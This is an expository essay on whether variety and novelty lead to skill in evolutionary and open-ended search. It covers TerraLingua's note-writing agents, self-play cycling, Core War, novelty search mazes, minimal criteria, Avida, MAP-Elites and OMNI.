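Even an undisputed rise in complexity may have nothing to do with improvement. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this about the history of life in 1996. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so its descendants had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Random change alone would therefore push the maximum complexity upward. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering between a wall and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter without aiming for it because the wall blocks the other direction.

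In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start at complexity 0. At each step a lineage moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, except that from 0 it can only go up. No lineage has an advantage or leaves more offspring than any other. After 100 steps the average complexity is about 8 and the most complex lineage is at about 34. After 10,000 steps these figures are about 80 and 340. Both keep rising without limit, in proportion to the square root of time. The lowest levels remain the most crowded, much as bacteria remain the most common form of life. Maley notes in passing that much of modern life is single-celled and has probably not changed much in complexity for a few billion years.

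Daniel McShea, a biologist, and Robert Brandon, a philosopher, argued in 2010 that complexity should tend to rise even without a lower limit to keep it from falling. By complexity they mean the number of different kinds of parts an organism has. If an organism starts with two identical parts, random mutations will affect each one separately, and the two will gradually diverge. Selection can oppose or reinforce this tendency, but isn't needed to start it.

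Eyes and brains are too well fitted to their tasks to have arisen by drift, but a rising curve of complexity still needs a control, for the same reason that rising activity does. If a shadow run with parents chosen at random produces the same curve, selection for better performance did not cause it.

### TerraLingua's societies of note-writers

Agents that run on language models can produce much richer artifacts than Tierra's programs or Hintze's paths. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, twenty such agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They must find food, can have offspring and live for at most 100 time steps. They can write notes, which the study calls artifacts, and leave them on the grid for others to read, copy, edit or destroy. The language model inside every agent never changes, so any lasting progress has to come from the notes.

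The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In Core, the standard version, food was scarce and writing used no energy. Creative added an instruction to be creative and innovative. In Artifact Cost, each note used 10 units of energy. In Inert, agents could write notes but never see any. Abundance had plenty of food and gave agents a memory of the previous 20 steps. Of the other three versions, one gave the scarce-food agents that longer memory, one removed their personalities, and one removed any hint about what to aim for.

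A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with every earlier note in the same run. Each score is the average of five attempts. The agents never saw the scores, so they could not tailor their notes to them. Four text formulas measured complexity, based on vocabulary, sentence structure, resistance to compression and how surprising a language model finds the text.

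| Version | Share of notes with novelty above 4.2 | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Core | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Abundance | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Artifact Cost | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Inert | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Most notes in every version scored zero. The share of highly novel notes was about five times as large in Abundance and Artifact Cost as in Core, but the notes in those two versions were simpler. Artifact Cost's notes were no more complex on average than those in Inert, where agents couldn't build on anything.

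The examples show how little a note needs to score high on novelty. "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because it was among the first notes in its world. Another note, which scored 4, described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer 10 units of energy when activated. The hub could not do this, because notes in TerraLingua are only text and the agents have no action for activating them.

High complexity did not indicate competence either. Agents in Creative wrote the most elaborate notes, almost ten each, but neglected to eat or reproduce. Their populations died out after 108 steps on average, barely longer than one lifetime. Core's populations wrote plainer notes and lasted 1,671 steps.

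*TerraLingua* treats novelty as insufficient and gives more weight to lineages, in which one note builds on another. A second Claude model, Haiku 4.5, reconstructed the lineages from the agents' records. The longest chain averaged 175 notes in Core and 102 in Abundance, which *TerraLingua* interprets as a sign that Abundance produced novelty without accumulation. But Core's populations also lasted four times as long. Dividing average chain length by average population lifespan gives about 0.10 notes per time step in Core and 0.24 in Abundance, so much of the difference in length may be due to the difference in lifespan.

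Either way, depth of descent still measures only copying and revision. A chain of 175 notes could contain steadily better methods for sharing food, or 175 rewordings of one invitation to collaborate. To tell which, someone would have to give the first note to one group of new agents and the last note to another, then see which group survives longer.

### Winning every match without getting better

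In a contest, a newcomer has to beat an opponent, so being different isn't enough. Many game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, have trained by self-play, in which a program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves as the player does, so nobody has to write harder tests. But the standard changes whenever the champion does, so a series of wins may not add up to overall improvement.

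Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem at its purest. Suppose a search keeps one champion and replaces it with any move that beats it. Rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. Score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Every champion scores 1 against the one before. Now test them all against a fixed panel of one rock, one paper and one scissors. Paper beats the rock, draws with the paper and loses to the scissors, so its average is

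$$\frac{1+\tfrac12+0}{3}=\frac12.$$

Rock and scissors also score ½. After a thousand rounds the search has recorded a thousand victories and no improvement at all.

A cycle can also hide decline. In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied this with games in which each player is a pair of numbers and higher numbers are better. In one game, only the number on which the two players differ least counts, and the player with the higher value wins. A champion with the numbers (10, 10) loses to a challenger with (11, 5), because their first numbers are closer and 11 is more than 10. Then (3, 6) beats (11, 5) on the second number, and (4, 1) beats (3, 6) on the first. After these three matches, the sum of the champion's numbers has fallen from 20 to 5. The latest champion would lose to the original, but a search that looks only at the last match cannot detect this.

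Real games usually mix cycles with genuine differences in strength. In 2019 David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate the two. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the margin by which player $v$ beats player $w$, with a negative margin for a loss, so that $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$. Define the strength of a player as its average margin over the whole population of $n$ players, counting 0 for a match against itself:

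$$f(v)=\frac1n\sum_w \phi(v,w).$$

Any game then splits into two parts,

$$\phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

The transitive part is what the result would be if only strength mattered. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero for every player.

Suppose A beats B by 7 points, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. The strengths are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Based on strength alone, A would beat C by 4, but the cyclic part adds 5 points in C's favor and reverses the result. A search that replaces A with C because C won therefore replaces the strongest player with the weakest. Strength depends on who is in the population, so it comes closest to the fixed measure of capability when the population is a panel chosen in advance.

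Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that many real games have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents the strength of a strategy, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. There are few such cycles among very weak or very strong strategies, but many at middling levels. If they are right, a search may cycle among mediocre strategies for a long time unless it keeps a wide enough variety of opponents to improve.

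The usual remedy for cycling is an archive of past champions. A newcomer must do well against the whole archive, which makes it harder to win by exploiting the latest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an archive slows the cycle. If the archive starts with one rock, paper is the best reply and is added. Scissors loses to the old rock, so it overtakes paper only when the archive contains three papers. Without the archive, scissors would be the best reply as soon as paper appeared. But no archive can produce progress in rock-paper-scissors, because there is no stronger move to find.

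Unlike an archive, which changes what the search selects for, a fixed panel measures what the search has achieved. The panel should play no part in choosing the champions, or the search may learn to beat only the panel. Biologists have used frozen opponents in this way. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, researchers freeze samples from earlier generations and can make them compete with their descendants. Taylor and colleagues report that fitness has risen continuously and that a curve with no upper limit describes it best, though this is improvement at the particular task of growing in a laboratory flask.

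### Core War against unseen opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined an archive with a panel in an experiment that evolved programs for Core War, a game from 1984. In the game, two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. Some scatter fatal instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones.

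In a first test, each search had a single fixed target, one of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 283 of the 294. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written ones, so each had mostly learned to handle its own target.

In the main experiment the target kept changing, because each round produced a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers varied how many past champions it had to face, and ran the experiment from 96 different starting warriors. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in the search. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these warriors that it beat or tied.

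Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the better warriors beat about 80% of the human panel. The archive also reduced cycling, as intended. When new warriors had to face as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among the champions fell by 77%. But generality rose even when each warrior had to beat only its immediate predecessor. Core War evidently has a large enough transitive part for a search to improve while it is still cycling.

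This contest clearly improved performance on held-out tasks, but variety in behaviour shrank. Champions from separate runs came to do well and badly against the same human opponents, and within each run the pattern of results changed less from round to round. Part of that slowdown comes from the method, since each addition to a long archive alters the challenge less than the one before. The convergence between separate runs surprised the researchers, who suggest that the runs are all converging on one general-purpose way of playing. This convergence is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. The warriors' code stayed as varied between runs as it had been at the start, so comparing only the programs would not have revealed that the champions were becoming stronger and more alike in behaviour.

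## Novelty search: when rewarding difference solves a task

In Core War, each new warrior had to win matches to survive. Novelty search has no such requirement and rewards a candidate only for being different. In the experiments that made the method well known, it solved a task that a search aimed directly at the solution almost never solved. But in a variation with two walls missing, novelty search almost always failed.

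### The algorithm

*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) gives a full account of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first published in 2008. The method takes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaces its fitness score, which measures progress towards an objective, with a novelty score.

The programmer chooses a behaviour description, which records what a candidate did, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it finished. In the earlier example of the two-legged robot, only the distance to the nearest stored result counted. Lehman and Stanley instead define the novelty of a candidate $x$ as its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

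$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour, which can come from the current population or the archive. A threshold again determines which candidates enter the archive, but the parents of new candidates are the most novel members of the current population.

The maze experiments used the squared distance between finishing points, with $k=15$ and a threshold that started at 6. With $k=3$ for simplicity, a robot that finishes 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7, so it enters the archive. A robot that finishes 1, 1 and 2 units away scores 2 and does not enter. The score also depends on when the robot appears. The first robot to reach a corner scores highly, but once fifteen others have finished there, the next one scores almost nothing.

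### Why it might not take forever

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for difference need not wander indefinitely, mainly because many genomes produce the same behaviour. Millions of different neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and novelty search treats them all as the same. Although the space of networks is effectively infinite, a closed maze has a limited number of places where the robot can finish. They contrast this with exhaustive search, which eventually finds the right solution by trying every possible one, and takes an enormous amount of computation.

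They also argue that the simple behaviours run out first. Their experiments used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks, which can only produce fairly simple behaviour, and adds nodes and connections through mutation. A two-legged robot, for example, will at first just fall over. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, but after a few ways to fall are in the archive, the robot can only score well by staying on its feet for a while. Eventually it has to walk to do anything new, even though walking is not a goal of the search.

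This is the strongest argument that searching for novelty will lead to skill, and it depends on easy novelty running out. A robot that could keep finding new ways to fall could keep being rewarded for novelty without ever standing up. NEAT seems less important. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with an algorithm that started with randomly structured networks, so starting with the smallest networks is not essential.

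### The two mazes

The robot in the maze had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions and four that showed roughly where the goal was. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT with identical settings. The fitness version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, the novelty version rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished, and the random version assigned scores at random. A robot solved the maze by finishing within five units of the goal.

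Both maps had dead ends that led close to the goal. On the hard map, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when it leads a search the wrong way like this. Their everyday example is a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

| Map | Novelty | Fitness | Random |
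|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium map, the fitness version always succeeded but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty. On the hard map, the fitness version did no better than random selection, while the successful novelty runs took about 35,000 trials on average. (A later passage in *Abandoning Objectives* gives the fitness version 4 successes on the hard map instead of 3, which doesn't change the comparison.)

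The hard map shows that an objective can be worse than useless as a guide, and that stepping stones to a solution can look like steps backwards. But the experiment still needed the objective. Novelty search cannot detect a solution, so the program had to check each robot against the goal to determine when to stop. Without that check, it would have bred from the successful robot only while its finishing point remained unusual.

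### Two missing walls

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls from the hard map, so that a robot could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search had solved the original map in almost every run, but it solved this one in only 5 of 100. That was not significantly better than the fitness version, so the objective was still a poor guide with the walls removed.

They had predicted the drop. In the closed maze, a robot that learns to avoid walls can reach places no other robot has reached, so avoiding walls is rewarded. In the open maze, a robot can score just as well by leaving and heading off at a slightly different angle from the previous robot. It ends up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze.

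Suppose the ground that robots can reach is ten times as wide and ten times as long as the maze. The maze then covers 1% of the ground, so a search that spreads its finishing points evenly will put 1% of its trials inside. Novelty search needed an average of 35,000 trials when the maze was closed. To get that many inside the maze now, it would have to run 3.5 million. If the ground were a hundred times as wide and as long as the maze, it would have to run 350 million. As the ground expands without limit, the robots never run out of new places to finish, but the share of trials that finish in the maze falls towards zero.

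An even spread is an idealisation. The robots start inside the maze, so early trials probably cluster there, and a robot may have to get round some walls before it finds the way out. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that the method does approach an even spread in the long run, because it "asymptotically behaves like a uniform random search process in the behavior space". They found their model consistent with one classic experiment. Such a search would be useful, because a programmer can mutate genomes but has no direct way to pick behaviours at random. It would also, in the long run, favour no behaviour over any other, skilled or unskilled.

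Novelty search can be slow to reach an even spread, and it can fail to reach one. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) tested a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. A search that used straight-line distance and no archive drifted to the outer turns and stayed there. It covered the whole spiral only when Salehi and colleagues measured distance along the curve and chose an encoding in which mutations did not favour either direction.

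An unlimited archive corrected the bias. As the outer turns filled up, the population swung back towards the centre, then out again, in smaller and smaller swings. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to correct it, and reliable coverage took more than 1,000. Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries in the closed hard maze, yet novelty search solved it in all 40 runs. A search that only has to reach one goal at some point may not need even coverage.

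### A robot that learns to walk

The second main experiment used a simulated two-legged robot with six joint movements. Its only inputs were two sensors that registered whether each foot was touching the ground. The fitness version of NEAT rewarded the distance travelled in 15 seconds. The novelty version's behaviour description recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second.

Across 50 runs, the gaits from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 metres for the fitness version. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling scores better than an early, clumsy attempt at walking. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

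Novelty search succeeded with this robot without an enclosure, though it had failed in the open maze, because walking is hard and leaving the maze was easy. A robot that falls immediately can only land near where it started, and the archive soon fills with those positions. To reach new ones farther out, the robot has to stay upright. In Lehman and Stanley's account, simulated physics restricts what the robot can do, as the walls did in the maze.

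The way they measured distance also helped, because it favoured differences between robots that had walked far, even though walking far was not an explicit goal of the search. They squared each robot's displacement, to match the fitness score, which was the square of the distance travelled. They then compared robots by squaring the differences between these values. If two robots are 1 and 2 metres from the start along the same line, their squared displacements are 1 and 4, and the squared difference is 9. If they are at 5 and 6 metres, the squared displacements are 25 and 36, and the squared difference is 121. The same one-metre gap therefore counts more than 13 times as much for the robots that have gone farther.

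### What counts as different

Lehman and Stanley varied the behaviour description in the closed hard maze to see how much it mattered. In one version, they recorded the robot's position 200 times during a trial instead of once at the end. The resulting description had 400 numbers and allowed vastly many possible behaviours. Performance did not drop significantly, even though the search could have spent its time on trivially different routes.

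They attribute this partly to NEAT, since chaotic routes generally need larger networks and so appear later. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, suggest another reason, based on a similar result with groups of robots. A robot cannot jump across the room between two measurements, so each number in the description limits the next. Most combinations of the numbers are therefore physically impossible, and robots can reach only a small part of the space.

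Lehman and Stanley also made the description cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Novelty search still worked when the grid had only four squares. It did worst with sixteen squares, taking about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times as many as usual.

Describing each robot only by its fitness, which depends on its distance from the goal, did far more harm. Novelty search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end near the goal can be the same distance from it as a robot on the correct route, on the other side of a wall. If the dead end is already in the archive, the second robot doesn't count as novel and the search loses it. The distance measure merged robots in quite different parts of the maze, not just robots near one another, as the coarse grid did.

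Whether a description will work depends less on how many features it has than on whether they separate the stepping stones and whether they can vary in ways unrelated to the task.

### Larger spaces and irrelevant features

In 2011, Cuccu and Gomez pointed out that earlier studies of novelty search had used problems with a limited number of "different" solutions. They tried a task with a much larger solution space and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. According to Gomes and colleagues, this was a deceptive box-pushing task, and a weighted sum of novelty and fitness did better than either alone. Novelty had not done significantly better than fitness in the open maze either. Both tasks were deceptive, which is where novelty search should have had its biggest advantage.

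Gomes and colleagues showed how irrelevant features can cause such a failure. In their task, five simulated robots shared a charging station that could hold only one of them at a time. A full battery held 1,000 units of energy and a robot used at least 5 a second, so a robot could last at most 200 seconds of the 250-second trial without recharging. To survive, the robots had to find the station and take turns.

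Gomes and colleagues compared two behaviour descriptions in 30 runs each. The simple one contained the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots. Novelty search with this description consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive, and did significantly better than a fitness search. Ten of the 30 fitness runs got close to the maximum score, but another ten never found a workable solution. In some of those, the robots barely moved, which saved energy but kept them from finding the station.

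The longer description added average speed and average distance from the station, which lowered the results significantly. Robots can easily move at different speeds or stay at different distances from the station without any of them surviving, so the search mostly explored those variations. In almost all the behaviours it explored, at most one robot survived. The scores were still changing when the runs ended after 400 generations, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap.

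Adding features did no harm in another of their experiments, in which seven robots had to gather in one place. One description recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group over time, and another recorded the number of clusters. Combining the two doubled the length from 50 numbers to 100 and gave slightly better results than either one alone. These two features constrain each other much more than speed and survival do, because robots in many separate clusters cannot all be near the centre.

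In this experiment, novelty search found strategies in which robots followed the walls before gathering. Fitness search did not, because robots spread out along the walls score badly at first, which leads it to abandon those strategies. But the best scores were about the same for both methods, so the only benefit of novelty search here was a wider range of solutions.

The charging results also need some care because the simple description contained the number of survivors and their energy, nearly the same two quantities that made up the fitness function. Novelty search did not use the fitness score, but the description Gomes and colleagues chose left few ways to be different that did not involve keeping robots alive. The description also hid some useful variety because it did not record speed. One of the cleverer strategies, in which robots waited near the station and moved little to save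 energy, was less common under this description.

### Better parents

A search for novelty might also help less directly, by favouring parents whose offspring are unusually varied. This would make the search better at finding whatever is needed later. Biologists and computer scientists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability, though they define it in different ways.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, measured two aspects of evolvability. Reachability is the share of possible behaviours that an individual's mutated offspring produce, and uniformity is how evenly the offspring are spread among those they do produce. In the hard maze, the researchers divided the finishing positions into 2,500 cells and generated 5,000 offspring from each robot. A robot whose offspring reach 500 cells would have a reachability of 0.2.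 The researchers used these offspring only for measurement, not in the search.

They compared novelty search with a fitness search, random selection and a method that rewarded individuals for pushing beyond the area already explored. They ran the comparison on the maze, a simulated arm that pushes a ball, and a toy mathematical problem. Individuals from novelty search had higher reachability and uniformity than those from the other methods. The advantage lasted long after the search had explored everywhere it could reach.

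This seems to happen because an area becomes less novel as individuals crowd into it, so the search favours offspring that land somewhere else. Parents whose offspring can travel far in a single mutation therefore do well. Doncieux and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting the population and freezing the set of behaviours used to compute novelty. Both measures dropped at the restart and stayed low. When they restarted the population but let the set keep changing, both measures soon recovered.

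This is good evidence for a real effect, but the title overstates it. Doncieux and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which novelty search produced lower evolvability than fitness did, including one with walking robots and one in mazes with narrow corridors. They suggest that solutions in these tasks may be too fragile, because most mutations of a walking robot make it fall. The maze study also used a population of only 25, which may have been too small to show the effect.

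The effect also concerns variety more than skill. Doncieux and colleagues assume that a parent with more varied offspring will adapt faster to a new challenge, but they did not test this by giving their robots a new task. They say the assumption fails if the behaviour description leaves out the variations that matter. Other definitions of evolvability include performance. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) cites a study that defines it as the average difference in fitness between parents and offspring. By that definition, a robot whose offspring finish all over the maze might score badly, since most of those places are far from the goal.

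### Where the selection came from

Novelty search did well in these experiments when becoming more skilled was one of the easiest remaining ways to be different. The walls made this true in the closed maze, gravity made it true for the walking robot, and the choice of which numbers to record made it true in the charging station task. None of these is part of the algorithm. The same algorithm did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls, and when Gomes and colleagues added two irrelevant numbers.

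A person usually chooses the behaviour description, and the choice takes some knowledge of the problem. Doncieux and colleagues give an example of a bad description, which records only the direction a maze robot faces at the end. The robot could then produce every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that exploration, diversity and final reward in novelty search all depend on the beliefs of the person who defines behaviour.

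Choosing a description still takes less knowledge than writing a good objective for a deceptive task. Gomes and colleagues point out that the designer needs some idea of which features matter, but does not need to know how they affect performance or in what order they have to evolve. In the hard maze, the designer had to know that position mattered but did not have to work out the route.

In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) used the same mazes but let a person pick promising behaviours for the program to build on, with short bursts of novelty search in between. This combination was three to four times faster than novelty search alone. Most other remedies combine novelty with some test of quality.

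Lehman and Stanley thought novelty search might not suit some problems, such as pattern classification, where no walls or physics limit what counts as a behaviour. They also noted that it does not refine a solution after finding one, unless the refinement happens to look new. In the maze, it can go on producing robots indefinitely after one has reached the goal, because there is always another point, a fraction of a unit away, where no robot has stopped. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find these new behaviours "underwhelming".

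## Selection: what a filter must measure to turn variety into skill

In the maze with two missing walls, robots could keep finishing in new places forever without learning to steer. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed barring any robot that leaves the maze from reproducing, however novel its finishing point, while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. This test partly makes up for the missing walls, but it checks only whether a robot stayed in the maze, and a search needs a filter that measures more than that to produce skill.

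### A pass mark

Lehman and Stanley called their rule a minimal criterion, a task that a candidate must complete before the search evaluates anything else about it. The search runs each candidate, rejects those that fail, and breeds from the most novel of the rest. A failed candidate still uses a trial but leaves no offspring, so the population stays inside the maze.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) studied how strict the criterion should be in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each steered by a neural network. To reproduce, a creature has to find ground whose mix of colours resembles its own and settle there, and its body then becomes part of the ground for others to match. The researchers required a colour match of 75%, 87.5% or 95%, and in a control they let every creature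 reproduce. They made 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each. The world stagnated when the criterion was very strict and when there was none. At intermediate strictness, the creatures kept diversifying in an orderly way.

However, a creature that matches perfectly has no more offspring than one that matches just well enough. A minimal criterion sets a minimum level of competence but does not favour improvement above it. That minimum could rise if the task itself changed. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and agents together, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful paths through them, although such a range need not include ever harder mazes.

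### Rewarding the steps as well as the goal

A graded reward favours improvement if the grades start low enough. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) showed this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* using Avida, a computer world rather like Tierra, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program in Avida could run faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

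The hardest of these functions, EQU, compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program that gets even one bit wrong earns no reward. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, performs any logic, and EQU needs at least five nands coordinated with other instructions. The shortest version the researchers could write took 19 instructions. Eight simpler functions earned smaller rewards, with the speed-up doubling for each nand a function requires, from 2 for the easiest to 32 for EQU.

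Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself and do nothing else. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, although they tried an average of about 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. They tried more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

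The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In the one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the first program with EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. But no single simpler function was essential. Each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU, and withdrawing the rewards for one or two of them lowered the success rate only from 46% to 34%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

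Selection had to reward the goal as well as the stepping stones. The mutation that completed EQU usually broke something else, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had made the result too easy to get by choosing a goal that could build on simpler, useful functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but someone who wants to build a capable machine still has to find the intermediate rewards. Logic functions are an easy case because anyone can rank them by counting the nand operations they need, while there is no comparable way to rank the steps towards a good scientific theory.

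### When selection removes the stepping stones

Rewarding progress can also prevent it, because some steps toward a new skill may be harmful. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, 111 steps of mutation led from the ancestor to the first program with EQU, and 18 of those steps were harmful. Two cut fitness by more than half. One of these two knocked out a simpler function immediately before EQU appeared, and when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Only two programs ever carried the damaged version without EQU, so a stricter filter could easily have removed both.

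Lehman and Stanley (2008) argued that selection in evolution may sometimes discourage complexity from increasing, much as a deceptive objective, such as closeness to the goal, can keep a robot from reaching that goal. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, calls evolution a double-edged sword. Small changes to a working clock are much more likely to produce another working clock than a random assembly of gears is, so building on survivors makes complex designs easier to find. But selection favours whichever design suits the circumstances, and that may be the simpler one. Darwin asked what advantage an intestinal worm would gain from being highly organised. Miconi concludes that evolution sustains a rise in maximum complexity under the right conditions but may prevent any rise under the wrong ones.

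A strict filter can make a search much slower. Suppose design A can lead to a much better design, C, only through B, which is slightly worse than A, and that each of the two mutations occurs in one copy in 1,000. A search that keeps only its best design discards B every time, so it reaches C only when both mutations occur in the same copy, which takes about a million copies. A search that keeps B needs about 1,000 copies of A and then 1,000 copies of B.

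### A champion in every cell

Quality-diversity algorithms protect designs like B by limiting which candidates compete. Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2011 that a candidate should compete only with others that resemble it, since a single contest of speed between bacteria and bears does nothing to produce the fastest bacterium. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, turned the idea into a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites. For a search over robot designs, it works like this:

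1. Choose a measure of performance, such as speed, and some features, such as height and weight. Divide each feature into bands, so that every combination of bands forms a cell.
2. Generate some designs at random, test them, and put the fastest of each kind into its cell as champion.
3. Pick a cell at random, copy its champion and mutate the copy.
4. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight. If its cell is empty or holds a slower design, the copy becomes champion there. Otherwise, discard it.
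5. Repeat from step 3.

Suppose the tall, light champion runs at 1.2 metres per second, and one of its mutants is tall and heavy and runs at 0.4. If the tall, heavy cell is empty, the mutant fills it. A later tall, heavy mutant runs at 0.6 and replaces the first. A tall, light mutant that runs at 1.1 is rejected because the champion in its cell is faster, even though the mutant is nearly twice as fast as the one now in the tall, heavy cell.

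Design B now survives unless it lands in the same cell as A, in which case the search throws it away as before. The choice of features therefore matters for the same reason as in novelty search.

Mouret and Clune tested the method on neural networks that look at eight pixels and report whether objects appear on both the left and the right. The features were how modular the network was and how much wiring it used. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary search, random sampling and the 2011 algorithm on every measure, including the performance of the single best network found, which was the only measure the conventional search tried to improve. Most champions had parents nearby on the map, but the full ancestry of the four champions that the researchers traced often passed through distant regions. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned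 to redo the experiments, but they cite a second study in which searching all the cells together produced better champions than searching each one separately.

The method is expensive, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge: it needs a great many performance tests. In the example of A, B and C, a map with 100 cells would choose each champion as a parent only once in 100 turns, so the crossing would take about 200,000 copies. With 500 cells it would take a million, no fewer than waiting for the double mutation. (A real map offers other routes to C, which this ignores.)

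The map is also finite, and this limit on variety is part of how MAP-Elites turns variety into skill. Ten bands for each of two features make 100 cells, and ten bands for each of six make a million. Once every reachable cell has a champion, the search can still improve the champions but can't add new kinds.

### Asking a model what is interesting

A search that invents its own tasks has no fixed list of features to map. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent in a simulated world and repeatedly chooses its next task, using a language model to judge which tasks are worth practising.

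The system first measures learning progress. It tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success at each task, one slower to respond than the other. A wide gap between them means that performance is changing, so the task gets more practice. Impossible and fully mastered tasks drop out because performance on them doesn't change. But an agent can also make progress on endless trivial variations, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different patterns. So the system gives a language model a list of the tasks that the agent already does well and asks which of the others a person would find interesting. It then multiplies the weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001.

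One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were numerical repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. If the agent progressed equally on all 105 possible tasks, the interesting ones would receive 14% of the practice without the language model's filter and 99% with it. The agent reached a success rate of at least 20% on 3 interesting tasks when it practised everything equally, on 9 with learning progress alone, and on 14 with both filters. It learned 82 of the 105 possible tasks with both filters and 55 with learning progress alone.

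Because the researchers fixed these tasks in advance, the gains show improved capability. But the researchers had also decided in advance what was boring. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed task list, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked them. The agent learned more tasks this way than with random proposals, but each method was tested only on tasks that had already come up in its own training, so that count is much weaker evidence of capability.

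*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds another check after a language model writes each new task. The system retrieves the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model judges whether the new one is still interesting. The archive can grow without limit, so the model writing the task can't read all of it at once and may repeat an old task it did not see.
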